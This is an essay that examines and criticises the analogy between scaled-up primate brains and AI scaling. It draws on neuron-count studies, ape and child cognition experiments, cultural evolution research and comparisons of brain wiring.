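# Critiques of the scaled-up primate brain as an analogy for AI scaling

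## The neuron count and the argument for scaling drawn from it

The scaled-up-brain argument infers the future of artificial intelligence (AI) from the anatomy of the human brain. In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues in Brazil reported that the human brain has roughly as many neurons as a primate brain of its size should have. Some writers on AI took this as a sign that evolution produced human intelligence by enlarging an existing kind of brain, without a new design. On this view, artificial neural networks might also reach or surpass human-level ability mostly by growing. Critics have objected to nearly every part of this reasoning, including the neuron count itself.

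### Counting the neurons

For years textbooks gave the human brain 100 billion neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes an informal 2007 survey of senior neuroscientists in which most thought the number was well established but none could cite an original source. Stereology, the usual technique for counting cells, samples thin slices of tissue and extrapolates to the whole. It works where cells are spread fairly evenly, which is not the case in a whole brain.

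Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent got around this in 2005 with the isotropic fractionator, which removes the unevenness by dissolving the tissue. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, applied it to the brains of four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died of non-neurological causes. They separated each brain into cerebral cortex, cerebellum and the rest, then ground the pieces in a detergent that breaks up cells but not their nuclei. They shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, so a small sample was representative. After marking every nucleus with a fluorescent dye, they counted the nuclei in a known volume under a microscope and scaled up to get the total number of cells. They then used an antibody against NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, to find what share of the cells were neurons. Each brain took four to six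 weeks. A few kinds of neuron lack NeuN, so the method misses them, though Azevedo and colleagues argue that they are too few to matter.

The average came to 86.1 billion neurons in brains averaging 1,509 g. To judge whether that is many or few for a primate, one needs a cellular scaling rule, a power law relating brain mass to number of neurons within one group of animals. With M for mass and N for neurons, Herculano-Houzel gives these rules:

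- rodents: M ∝ N^1.55
- primates: M ∝ N^1.056

A tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times heavier but a primate brain only about 11 times heavier. This is probably because rodent neurons, including their branches and fibres, get bigger as their number increases, while the average primate neuron stays about the same size. A capuchin monkey's 52 g brain has 3.7 billion neurons, while the 75 g brain of the capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion. A rodent brain as heavy as a human's, at 1.5 kg, would have 12 billion neurons, and one with the human count of 86 billion would weigh about 35 kg, roughly four times as much as a blue whale's brain.

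The rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a 1.5 kg primate brain. It was derived without human data, so the human count was a real test of it. That count was 86 billion, about 8% below the prediction. Azevedo and colleagues also compared the count with the prediction for each part of the brain, using the part's actual mass.

| Part of the brain | Neurons expected (billions) | Neurons counted (billions) | Difference |
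|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, 1,508 g | 93.8 | 86.1 | −8% |
| Cerebral cortex, 1,233 g | 22.4 | 16.3 | −27% |
| Cerebellum, 154 g | 77.9 | 69.0 | −11% |
| Rest, 118 g | 0.62 | 0.69 | +11% |

People quote the result for the cortex much less often. Herculano-Houzel's own comparison gives an even wider gap, with 25 billion neurons predicted and 16 billion found, because it starts from the 1.4 kg cortex expected in a typical primate brain of 1.5 kg. She describes the human cortex as slightly below expectation, which understates a shortfall of between a quarter and a third in the part of the brain most closely tied to reasoning and language.

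Azevedo and colleagues reasonably answer that the six primate species behind the rule deviate from it by about as much as humans do. But if a miss of 27% counts as conforming, the standard is loose. Six species are also not many from which to fit a line, though Herculano-Houzel reports that five more primates later fell on the same one. The cortical count is unsettled too. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages for the human cortex were 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion neurons. The highest is close to the prediction, and the lowest is less than half of it.

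The finding mattered to neuroscientists because it displaced an older account of human intelligence. Elephants and whales have bigger brains than people do, so anatomists had stressed that the human brain is five to seven times larger than expected for a mammal of our body size. Azevedo and colleagues found it only about 11% heavier than expected for a primate of 75 kg. That figure depends heavily on leaving out the great apes. Including them lowers the expected brain mass for a 70 kg body from 1,247 g to 557 g, which makes humans look exceptional again. Azevedo and colleagues suggest that gorillas and orangutans are the exceptions because their bodies are unusually large for their brains. The argument about AI relies on the rule relating neurons to brain mass because that rule does not involve body size.

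### From primate brains to artificial networks

In machine learning, a parameter is a number in an artificial network that is adjusted during training. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion. A neural scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a network's error from its number of parameters, amount of training data or training computation. Such curves have held over very wide ranges. OpenAI, for example, forecast the performance of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The scaling hypothesis is the bolder claim that larger networks trained with more data and computation will keep gaining general ability without a basic change of method. Even when a network's error at predicting text falls exactly as forecast, people can disagree about how much general ability the network has gained.

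Gwern made the comparison with primates early in this literature. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay responding to GPT-3, held that powerful networks are just weak ones made bigger, much as "human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains". The comparison takes up a single sentence and serves more as an illustration than as a proof.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the idea its fuller and better-known form in *Will scaling work?* (2023), a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. Believer concedes that language models make embarrassing mistakes, but replies that chimpanzees surely make worse ones, and that those failures do not reveal a limit of primate brains that "3x scale plus some finetuning" could not have fixed. Believer then cites Herculano-Houzel to argue that primates must have some neural architecture that scales unusually well, since rodents and insectivores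 get fewer extra neurons from extra brain mass. Believer likens this architecture to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which gains more from added size than earlier recurrent networks. Believer adds that primates lived in a niche that rewarded small gains in intelligence, with hands to use and clever companions to deal with, so evolution kept enlarging the brain.

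Patel does not assert all this outright. The passage is in an appendix of considerations, and Patel admits to not understanding them well enough to say what they imply for scaling. Skeptic does not respond to it. Elsewhere in the essay, Believer gives a different account of human origins, in which language and culture played a large part. Patel's own estimate, which does not depend on the primate argument, was a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AI able to do most cognitive labour by 2040.

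Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The human brain has the number of neurons expected of a primate brain its size.
2. So its design was not importantly changed.
3. So the larger number of neurons explains human ability.
4. So artificial networks will gain ability from size in the same way.

Counting neurons can directly support only the first of these. A brain could have the expected number of cells and still connect them differently, and a species could owe its abilities to something other than its cells. Extending the argument to artificial networks adds another difficulty, because "scaling" means something different there. A cellular scaling rule relates a brain's number of neurons to its weight and includes no measure of performance, while a neural scaling law relates a network's size to its error. So when Believer compares the primate brain to the transformer, the primate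 advantage is more neurons per gram, and the transformer's is less error for a given size. The two are comparable only if more neurons bring more ability, which step 3 was supposed to establish.

### How firm is the count?

In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely challenged the figure of 86 billion neurons. He did not dispute the counting method, but asked what four men's brains can tell us about everyone else's. The standard 95% range for a population average is the sample mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of brains, and t is a factor that grows as the sample shrinks. For the four men, s is 8.1 billion and t is 3.18, so the margin is 13 billion either way. The data support an average for men between 73 and 99 billion.

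In 2013 Lent's group used the same method on a second set of brains, from five women aged 71 to 84 without cognitive impairment. They averaged 67.3 billion neurons, with a range for the population average of 61 to 73 billion, so the two ranges barely touch. Goriely considers the possible explanations and finds none convincing. The women's brains were lighter, but among the five, the lighter ones did not have fewer neurons. The lightest, at 1,014 g, had 72 billion, and the heaviest, at 1,403 g, had 63 billion. There is also no good evidence that men and women with brains of equal weight differ in neuron number, or that healthy ageing destroys many neurons in the cortex. Unnoticed differences in dissection or preparation remain possible.

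Lent, a senior author of the 2009 study and head of the group that counted the women's brains, disagreed. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the figure against criticisms of sample size and method, stresses how hard it is to work with human brains after death, and recommends caution in using such estimates. That difficulty explains why the samples are so small, but it does not narrow the ranges. Christopher von Bartheld, who has written with Herculano-Houzel on the history of cell counting, also replied, taking a position Goriely would probably accept. According to the Darwinian Conservatism blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), von Bartheld granted that no single number fits every brain but held that approximate ranges are still worth having, since sex, age, brain mass and life history all plausibly affect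 the count.

For the scaled-up-brain argument the exact total matters less than the distance from the primate rule, and here the women's brains allow a second test. They averaged 1,291 g. Starting from 93.8 billion neurons at 1,508 g, the rule predicts

93.8 × (1,291 / 1,508)^(1/1.056) ≈ 81 billion.

The women's count of 67.3 billion was about 17% below the predicted 81 billion, twice the men's shortfall. The men's prediction of 94 billion falls within the range Goriely calculates for them, but the women's prediction lies well outside theirs. This difference should not be given too much weight, because the rule has its own margin of error and describes differences between species, not between groups of people. It is fairer to pool all nine brains into a rough human average of about 76 billion neurons at 1,388 g, about 13% below the 87 billion the rule predicts.

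So step 1 survives in a weaker form. The human brain is plainly built on the primate pattern, since a rodent brain as heavy as the women's brains were on average would have only about 11 billion neurons. But it seems to have somewhat fewer neurons than the pattern predicts, most clearly in the cortex. This shortfall doesn't support the view that humans are special because they have unusually many neurons. It is also a minor problem for step 2, because a cortex with fewer neurons in the same mass has more tissue per neuron, and we can't tell from a neuron count what that extra tissue does.

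The uncertainty barely affects the gap between humans and other apes. Franchini and Pollard (2015), in *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, give estimates of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. Even the low end of Goriely's range for women, 61 billion, is more than twice the chimpanzee figure, and the high end of the range for men is three and a half times that figure. Even if Believer's "3x" were well off, humans would still have far more neurons than any other living primate.

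### What the 2009 papers claim about intelligence

Azevedo and colleagues suggest that humans may outthink other primates simply because the human brain is the largest among primates and has correspondingly more neurons. They cite a comparison by other researchers, which found that absolute brain size predicts cognitive ability across non-human primate species better than brain size relative to the body does. Applying this finding to humans assumes that the trend continues beyond the brain sizes of other primates.

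Herculano-Houzel's review of the same year is more careful. She calls it "tempting to infer" that a primate's abilities follow directly from its number of neurons, but she thinks anatomical arrangement may also contribute, in combination with the large number of neurons. Her examples are the relative size of areas within the cortex, the volume of white matter (the long connecting fibres) at the front of the brain and the size of particular parts of the cerebellum. Her counts could not have ruled out an effect of arrangement, because they covered only large divisions such as the whole cortex. Someone can therefore accept everything in her paper and still reject step 2.

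She also doubts that ability rises in proportion to the number of neurons. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons, yet she does not expect the two gaps in ability to be equal. Because neurons work in combination, she expects ability to rise much faster than their number, possibly with a threshold once a brain passes some critical point in processing information. This helps the argument for scaling in one respect, since it would explain how only a threefold increase could separate people from apes. It is less useful for forecasting, because a threshold known from a single case does not show where the next one lies, or whether there is one, and the review contains no measurements that would locate it.

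Finally, Herculano-Houzel warns against using the rule to compare individuals. A relation that holds across species need not hold within one, and in her preliminary data on rats of the same age, brain size and neuron number were not correlated. Among people, she notes, a study of families found no significant link between brain size and general cognitive ability. She thinks individual differences come more from the number and kind of connections between neurons, which depend on genes and experience, including learning.

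## Culture and language as a rival explanation of human ability

Even if the human brain is an enlarged primate brain, its size may not explain why people are so capable. The main rival explanation to step 3 is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge passed on and added to over generations until no individual could invent it alone. On this account, a person raised without other people's knowledge would have few of the usual human abilities, despite having the usual number of neurons.

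### The same tests for apes and children

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues in Leipzig looked for a prediction that would distinguish the two explanations. If people simply have more general brain power, young children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of problem. But if people are specialised for learning from each other, children should at some age lead only in social skills. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, most living in African and Indonesian sanctuaries, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools. The social tasks involved copying a demonstrated solution, using gestures, following someone's gaze and working out what a person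 was trying to do.

| Tasks | Children (% correct) | Chimpanzees (% correct) | Orangutans (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Using a stick, 74% of the chimpanzees but only 23% of the children raked in a reward. This result matters for step 3 because, as Tomasello and Moll (2010) concluded, more "cerebral computing power" should have put the children ahead on every task, and it did not.

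Children did better than both ape species on the three causality tasks that required a judgment before acting. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the human speciality might therefore be reasoning about hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example. In the social average, one task of three trials, social learning, accounts for about two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

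In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, the primatologists de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) objected that the apes had faced a harder test. The children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and dealt with their own species, while the apes were alone and confined, facing a human. Herrmann's group replied that most of these handicaps should have lowered the apes' physical scores too. Only the experimenter's species could plausibly have lowered the social scores alone, and the one study that had compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference. The children had also been shyer than the apes around unfamiliar people and objects. But the group added that children tend to follow a demonstrator's exact method, while apes often prefer their own, so the chimpanzees' 10% on social learning may partly reflect their preferences.

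A later criticism is harder to answer. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) argues that children in such studies have spent their whole lives among adults who point at things and hand them over, while most of the apes have not. In an earlier pointing experiment, the only two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children. Even Tomasello and Call (2008), who defend such comparisons, cite evidence that human-raised apes have more cognitive skills than wild ones.

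If Leavens and colleagues are right, the 2007 experiment provides little evidence about which social skills humans evolved. But their criticism doesn't support step 3, because it attributes the results to experience instead of inherited social skill, and neither explanation relies on neuron number. That experience, growing up among people who point and explain, is itself part of human culture.

Data from monkeys support step 3 better. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons given the tasks had results largely comparable to those of apes. Since baboons have far fewer neurons than gorillas, either neuron number matters little for these skills, or the tests are too coarse to detect its effect. If the tests are too coarse, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence that extra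 neurons bring no general advantage. The children's brains also had years of development ahead of them.

### Explorers, cassava and the collective brain

Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, uses history and anthropology to argue for the cultural explanation. His book *The Secret of Our Success* describes European explorers who were stranded in places where foragers had lived well for thousands of years. The explorers regularly starved, even though they had human brains and every reason to think hard. In Patel's 2025 interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich mentions an expedition in Australia whose camels escaped and did fine. The camels could smell water from a mile away and detoxify plants in their guts, whereas people rely on learned techniques to find and process food.

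One such technique makes bitter cassava safe to eat. The root contains cyanide, and rinsing it improves the taste but leaves enough poison to build up over the years. South American populations developed a long procedure that removes the danger. When the plant reached Africa without the full procedure, people ate it badly processed and fell ill. Nobody needs to understand the chemistry for the procedure to evolve. Families that process cassava more thoroughly are healthier and have more children, and their neighbours copy what they do, including their recipes. Researchers who questioned Hadza bow makers in Tanzania found similar gaps in understanding. The makers knew something of how a bow works, but not why the wood's compression matters, and they couldn't say what a different wood would do because they had never tried one.

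The explorers and the foragers had the same kind of brain, so the comparison holds brain size fixed and varies the culture. It shows that a human brain alone is not enough, but it can't show that a chimpanzee's brain would have been enough with the right teachers.

Henrich's larger claim is about the collective brain, his term for a population whose size and connections determine how much knowledge it can hold and improve. He tells Patel about the Dorset people of the Arctic, who spread out, lost contact as their languages diverged, and began to lose technology. The Inuit, who had dog sleds, boats and bows, then displaced them. Neanderthals are a more direct problem for step 3. Their brains were larger than ours, but ancient DNA suggests they lived in very small groups, and a better-connected population replaced them. Henrich thinks the individuals in that expanding population may even have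 been less able to process information than Neanderthals, though he admits that nobody knows what gave the population its advantage.

### Does culture replace brain size or depend on it?

Few species have much culture, which is odd if culture is so useful. Henrich explains this as a start-up problem. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal can use that tissue either to work things out alone or to learn from others. A brain built for social learning is worth the energy only if others already know something useful, and they won't know much until such brains exist.

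Henrich thinks several circumstances got human ancestors past this point two or three million years ago. The climate began to fluctuate faster, though slowly enough that the previous generation's knowledge was still useful. In a very stable world, instincts would work better than learning from others, and in a very unstable one, each animal would have to learn for itself. These ancestors also had hands free for tools, and predators on the savanna probably kept them in large groups, where somebody was more likely to be doing something worth copying.

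Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues turned this account into a computer model. Simulated individuals are born, learn by themselves or from others, and sometimes move between groups. Their survival and reproduction depend on what they know and on a penalty that rises with the square of brain size. Larger brains can store more knowledge, and more knowledge in the group favors brains that can absorb it, so growth in either promotes growth in the other. In the model, this process also leads to longer childhoods and bigger groups.

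The runaway version of this process requires fairly special conditions. Copying must be accurate, and some individuals must discover things on their own so that there is something to copy. The environment must be rich enough to reward extra knowledge. The most successful individuals must not have too many more offspring than the rest, because that would favour brains suited to solitary discovery. A simulation can show that this explanation is internally consistent, but other accounts of human evolution may fit the same facts.

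In this model, brain size is still part of the explanation, because culture depends on large brains and also causes them. Henrich told Patel that primates with larger brains are usually better at solving problems. The essay *Limits to Learning* argues that larger artificial networks learn more from a given amount of data, and that the same is probably true of brains. The benefits of a big brain outweigh its drawbacks when there is a lot to learn. So step 3 seems wrong as a complete explanation but plausible as part of one, since tripling the neurons may have been necessary for human culture but far from sufficient.

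Once culture is established, human ability can grow even as brains shrink. According to Henrich, human brains have shrunk over the last 10,000 years, while people built cities and developed sciences. He suggests that specialisation made this possible because no individual had to know everything any longer.

Language complicates the question because people both learn it and use it to learn other things. Tomasello's group argues that skills for reading intentions and sharing attention come first, and that children use them to learn their native language from the people around them. In Henrich's account of the Dorset, a shared language keeps a population's collective brain connected, and diverging languages break it up. The 2007 experiment cannot separate the effect of language from that of other social skills, because the children had already been talking for about a year. Neither account shows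 that an ape-sized brain could have handled a human language.

### Culture in chimpanzees and bumblebees

Claims that cumulative culture is uniquely human have weakened since 2024. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether animals can learn from others something they could not have worked out alone. The researchers put a peanut dispenser in the enclosures of two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, drop the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of the 66 animals managed this in three months, although some tried hard. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Fourteen others learned the skill, all after watching it done at least nine times.

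*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar finding. To reach sugar water in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab aside and then push a red one. Untrained colonies failed for up to 24 days. Of 15 bees that foraged alongside a trained demonstrator, five learned to open the box, two of them proficiently. A bee's brain is tiny compared with any primate's, so this kind of learning evidently doesn't require a large brain.

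In both experiments, though, humans invented the skills. The animals learned something they could not discover on their own, which is one part of cumulative culture, but the skills did not improve from one generation to the next. Three months is also much shorter than a chimpanzee's life. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, 2024) reports a few instances of actual accumulation in wild chimpanzees. Some communities use complex sets of tools, and others use simpler versions of the same tools. Genetic markers indicate that migrating females once linked these communities. UZH News, the University of Zurich's news service, presents this link as a sign that the complex sets developed from the simple ones.

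Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, write that it is no longer controversial that great apes have some culture. Researchers now argue about which kinds of social learning produce it, and whether human culture depends on a special kind. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that animal traditions can accumulate and be copied accurately. They think human culture is unique because this process has no evident stopping point in people. If they are right, humans removed a limit on something other animals have in small amounts, rather than acquiring culture from nothing. The evidence from bees and termite-fishing chimpanzees doesn't show whether extra neurons removed that limit.

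### What writers on AI conclude from this

Magnus Vinding's essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) uses the cultural account to argue against the expectation that AI will exceed us as we exceed chimpanzees. Vinding attributes most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to symbolic language and to technology that builds on earlier technology. Each was a step from zero to one, which can happen only once. Physics, for example, can become more accurate, but nobody can again go from having no physics to having some. These changes also took place mostly between early and modern humans, through exchange among many brains, so Vinding doubts that a single machine with a better "brain" would suddenly surpass everyone.

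The findings on chimpanzees suggest that what Vinding counts as zero is closer to a small amount. The argument can be repaired by moving the unrepeatable step to the point where culture became open-ended. But the fact that a step cannot be repeated does not determine how much can still follow it, or how fast. Vinding calls the growth of human knowledge a story of recursive self-improvement and describes later gains as merely quantitative, but quantitative gains can be very large. A system that added to knowledge a thousand times faster than people do would matter a great deal, even if it was not the first to add to it.

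Other writers use the same premise to argue that AI ability has a limit. If human ability lies mostly in accumulated knowledge, and a model learns by imitating the record of that knowledge, then the record limits what the model can learn. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans take a related position in a 2025 article in *Science*. They treat large models as cultural technologies that let people use what others have worked out, rather than as individual minds on the way to surpassing ours. On this view, comparing a model with a brain of any size is irrelevant.

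The ceiling applies to systems that only imitate, but not to those that can also test their ideas. In chess, Vinding's own example, computers passed the best human player in 1997. On the estimates Vinding cites, a perfect player would be about 700 rating points above the best human ever, enough to win almost every game. A chess program can find good moves that no person has written down because it can check where they lead. How far this extends to other fields depends on how well a system can check its work there, which calling a model a cultural technology doesn't settle.

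The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies differently, disputing the idea that AI must repeat the human route. He argues that social learning was essential for people because large brains need disproportionately more resources and every brain eventually dies. Suppose discovering N pieces of knowledge in one brain takes K × N² units of resources, where K is the amount needed for a single piece. A hundred discoveries would then take 10,000K in a single brain, but only 100K, plus a little for copying, if a hundred brains made one each and shared them. If one brain needed only K × N, sharing would save nothing. Shah thinks artificial networks are closer to this second case, and they do not age. One large network could then do without a society of learners, although Shah expects that in practice AI will learn from people so that it can use what they already know.

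The weak point is the assumption about how much computation is needed. Every training example has to pass through the network, so doubling both the number of parameters and the amount of data roughly quadruples the computation. Whether knowledge grows fast enough to make up for this is an empirical question. If it doesn't, many systems that share their discoveries may be a better use of resources than one giant system. That would be closer to Henrich's picture than to step 4.

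Some defenders of scaling go further and argue that culture is itself a product of scaling, because language and culture appeared once a primate brain had enough spare capacity to support them. The model by Muthukrishna and colleagues only partly fits this, since it needs several favourable conditions besides capacity, and Neanderthals died out despite their larger brains. A more modest version of the argument has better support. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* notes that when a generation of animals dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. Humans gained enormously by reducing that loss. AI developers never faced it on the same scale, because they train networks on humanity's accumulated record from the start. That removes one obstacle to capable AI, but it also means we should not expect AI to make the sudden jump that humans made by overcoming it.

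Patel put the most ambitious version of the cultural argument for powerful AI to Henrich. If knowledge depends on the size and connectedness of a population, AIs ought to be far better at culture than we are. They could copy everything one of them knows without years of teaching, and their numbers could grow into the billions. A successful company is hard to imitate, even for its own later managers, but a company staffed by AIs could be duplicated a thousand times, along with its habits. This argument does not depend on step 3, because it relies on the number of systems and the links between them. It would work with networks no larger than a human brain.

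Henrich found the idea interesting and said he had no strong opinions about it, but he saw several ways it could go wrong. Many innovations began as copying errors, which perfect copying would eliminate. Chance meetings also matter, and he pointed to research finding that Silicon Valley firms cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, epidemics and bad weather constantly force new information into human societies, and he worried that a very uniform population of AIs would lack such shocks. A perfect copy of a successful firm might fail ten years later because everything around it had changed. Patel suggested that language models' notorious errors could supply some of the missing variation, and Henrich said there might be a way to harness them. He also thought keeping many different versions of a firm could solve the problem of outdated copies.

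## Differences in wiring and development that a neuron count leaves out

The cultural explanation has little to do with the brain's circuits. A separate objection concerns step 2, the inference that a brain with the expected number of neurons has kept its old design. A method that measures only the number of neurons, or their energy use, can't distinguish two brains that match on that measure but have very different circuits. The isotropic fractionator is an extreme case because it dissolves all the connections before the count.

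This removes a reason to believe step 2 but doesn't show that step 2 is false. Testing that requires evidence other than the neuron count.

### Elephants, whales and dinosaurs

If the number of neurons largely determined ability, species with more neurons should generally be more capable, and some evidence supports this. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024) points out that octopuses, which use tools and have long memories, have about 500 million neurons, more than any other invertebrate. Some crows and parrots, which have small brains but advanced abilities, have more densely packed neurons in the forebrain than primates do.

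The elephant is an obvious problem for explaining intelligence by neuron count. In 2014 Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion in the cerebral cortex, about a third of the number in the human cortex. So perhaps only neurons in the cortex matter for intelligence. That would weaken the scaled-up-brain argument, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum too, and humans fall furthest below the primate rule in the cortex.

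Whales are hard to reconcile with the claim that neuron count explains human intelligence, even when only cortical neurons are counted. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has 37.2 billion neurons in its neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the mammalian cortex. That is more than twice the number Azevedo and colleagues counted in the human cortex. Mortensen's group concluded that the number of neocortical neurons cannot explain why people are more intelligent than whales.

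Herculano-Houzel doubts such counts, which come from stereology and so can be inaccurate where tissue is uneven. Her group has counted neurons in pigs, antelopes and a giraffe, which belong to the same branch of mammals as whales. Across these species, the number of cortical neurons rises slowly with cortical mass, much as it does across rodents. If whales follow the same rule, even their largest cortices have fewer neurons than ours. But this prediction is weaker evidence than a direct count in whales, and a lineage can depart from the rule its relatives follow, as primates did.

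If the whale count is right, neuron count alone does not rank species by ability, unless pilot whales are far more capable than they appear. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a discussion between two writers on AI risk, includes a physical explanation. Signals take longer to travel between neurons in a huge, sparsely packed brain, so equal numbers need not bring equal ability. On this explanation, both the number of neurons and their arrangement matter.

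In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated from the size of fossil skull cavities that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had two to three billion neurons in its forebrain, about as many as a baboon, and suggested that it was comparably intelligent. *How smart was T. rex?* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2024) revised the estimates of brain size and neuron density, arrived at far fewer neurons, and argued that even a correct count would be a poor guide to how an extinct animal thought.

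Some critics of the scaled-up-brain argument point to large dinosaurs, which existed for well over a hundred million years. Extra brain tissue is a relatively small burden on a large animal, so if intelligence came easily from brain size, dinosaurs had ample opportunity to develop it first. Their failure to do so suggests that their circuits gained little from being enlarged, and that the ancestors of primates later acquired better ones. It might instead mean only that intelligence was not very useful to dinosaurs.

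Defenders of scaling can accept that primates have better circuits. Chimpanzees are already exceptionally capable animals, so whatever made primate brains worth enlarging probably evolved before humans and chimpanzees separated, and growth could explain most of the later difference in ability. This is a good reply. It means that comparisons with whales and dinosaurs can refute a general law linking neurons to intelligence, but only comparisons with our closest relatives can show whether the design changed between apes and people.

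### Where the connections go

*Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025) compared the large-scale wiring of the whole cortex in 30 humans, 23 chimpanzees and eight macaques. It used scans that record how water moves through the brain. Water moves most easily along nerve fibres, so software can trace the likely routes of the large fibre bundles, or tracts.

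Brains of different shapes are hard to compare, since a spot on one cortex may have no obvious counterpart on another. Bryant and colleagues got around this with a "connectivity blueprint", which describes each point on the cortex by its connections instead of its position. They traced 18 tracts that all three species have. The blueprint is a table with a row for every point on the cortex and a column for every tract, and each entry gives the strength of the connection between the two. To compare two rows, they used a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its basic form is

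D = Σ pₜ × ln(pₜ / qₜ),

where pₜ and qₜ are the shares of each point's connections that belong to tract t. Identical rows have a divergence of zero. If there were only two tracts, a point with an 80:20 split would have a divergence of about 0.19 from a point with a 50:50 split.

For each point on the human cortex, the researchers searched the entire cortex of the other species for the closest match. Where even the best match was poor, the human pattern had no real equivalent in the other brain. They then looked up each poorly matched area in a database of human brain-imaging studies to see which kinds of tasks activate it.

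| Area of human cortex | Tract behind the difference | The same connection in other species | Associated functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain | Arcuate fascicle | Much weaker in both | Language (left), emotion (right) |
| Temporoparietal junction, mainly on the right | Inferior longitudinal fascicle | Not found in either | Social cognition |
| Upper frontal cortex | Superior longitudinal fascicle, second branch | Much weaker in both | Working memory, reasoning, spatial cognition |
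| Lower frontal cortex | Arcuate fascicle | Some in chimpanzees, little or none in macaques | Language (left) |

Bryant and colleagues found the main human-specific patterns in temporal and parietal areas, and the middle temporal gyrus differed most. These areas lie further back than the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that theories of human uniqueness usually focus on. The lower frontal cortex seems to have begun changing earlier, in the ancestors humans share with chimpanzees.

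These results are direct evidence against the strictest reading of step 2, but they have limits. All the chimpanzees were female, and the results depend on landmarks that the researchers chose for tracing each tract. The human scans were sharper than the chimpanzee scans, which could make long connections easier to find in people. But the macaque scans, taken after death, were the sharpest of all and did not show the human pattern either. The database shows that an area is active during language tasks, for example, but not that its unusual wiring makes language possible.

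None of the 18 tracts is new, but where they end and how strongly they connect there differ. The overall change is modest. Pang, Rilling and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary shaping of human brain dynamics*, divided the human and chimpanzee cortex into 114 matching regions and mapped the connections between them. Only 23 connections were unique to humans and six to chimpanzees. Shared connections had similar relative strengths in both species. The two networks also divided into clusters to nearly the same degree, with a modularity score of 0.54 for humans and 0.56 for chimpanzees. The clearest difference was that human regions had shorter paths to one another through the network.

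Pang and colleagues then put the human and chimpanzee wiring maps into a computer model of brain activity and gradually made all the regions more excitable. The human regions responded much more alike than the chimpanzee regions did, which in the model helps distant parts of the brain work together. The standard deviation of their response ranges was 0.12 for humans and 0.48 for chimpanzees. So a small difference in wiring can have a large effect on activity, at least in a simulation. But macaques and marmosets, at 0.23 and 0.31, were both closer to humans than chimpanzees were, so this measure does not rise or fall steadily with a primate's intelligence.

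### More connections per neuron

A neuron count also leaves out how many connections each neuron has. According to Lancaster, human cortical neurons have longer and more branched dendrites (the fibres that receive signals) than chimpanzee neurons, and about four times as many dendritic spines, the tiny swellings on which many synapses form. Since the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as that of other great apes, it would have around eight times as many of these connections.

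Lancaster puts the increase at roughly 14 trillion synapses. That figure follows if 16 billion human neurons have 1,000 spines each and 8 billion ape neurons have 250 each. By other estimates, a human cortical neuron has several thousand synapses, so the human-to-ape ratio is probably more reliable than the total.

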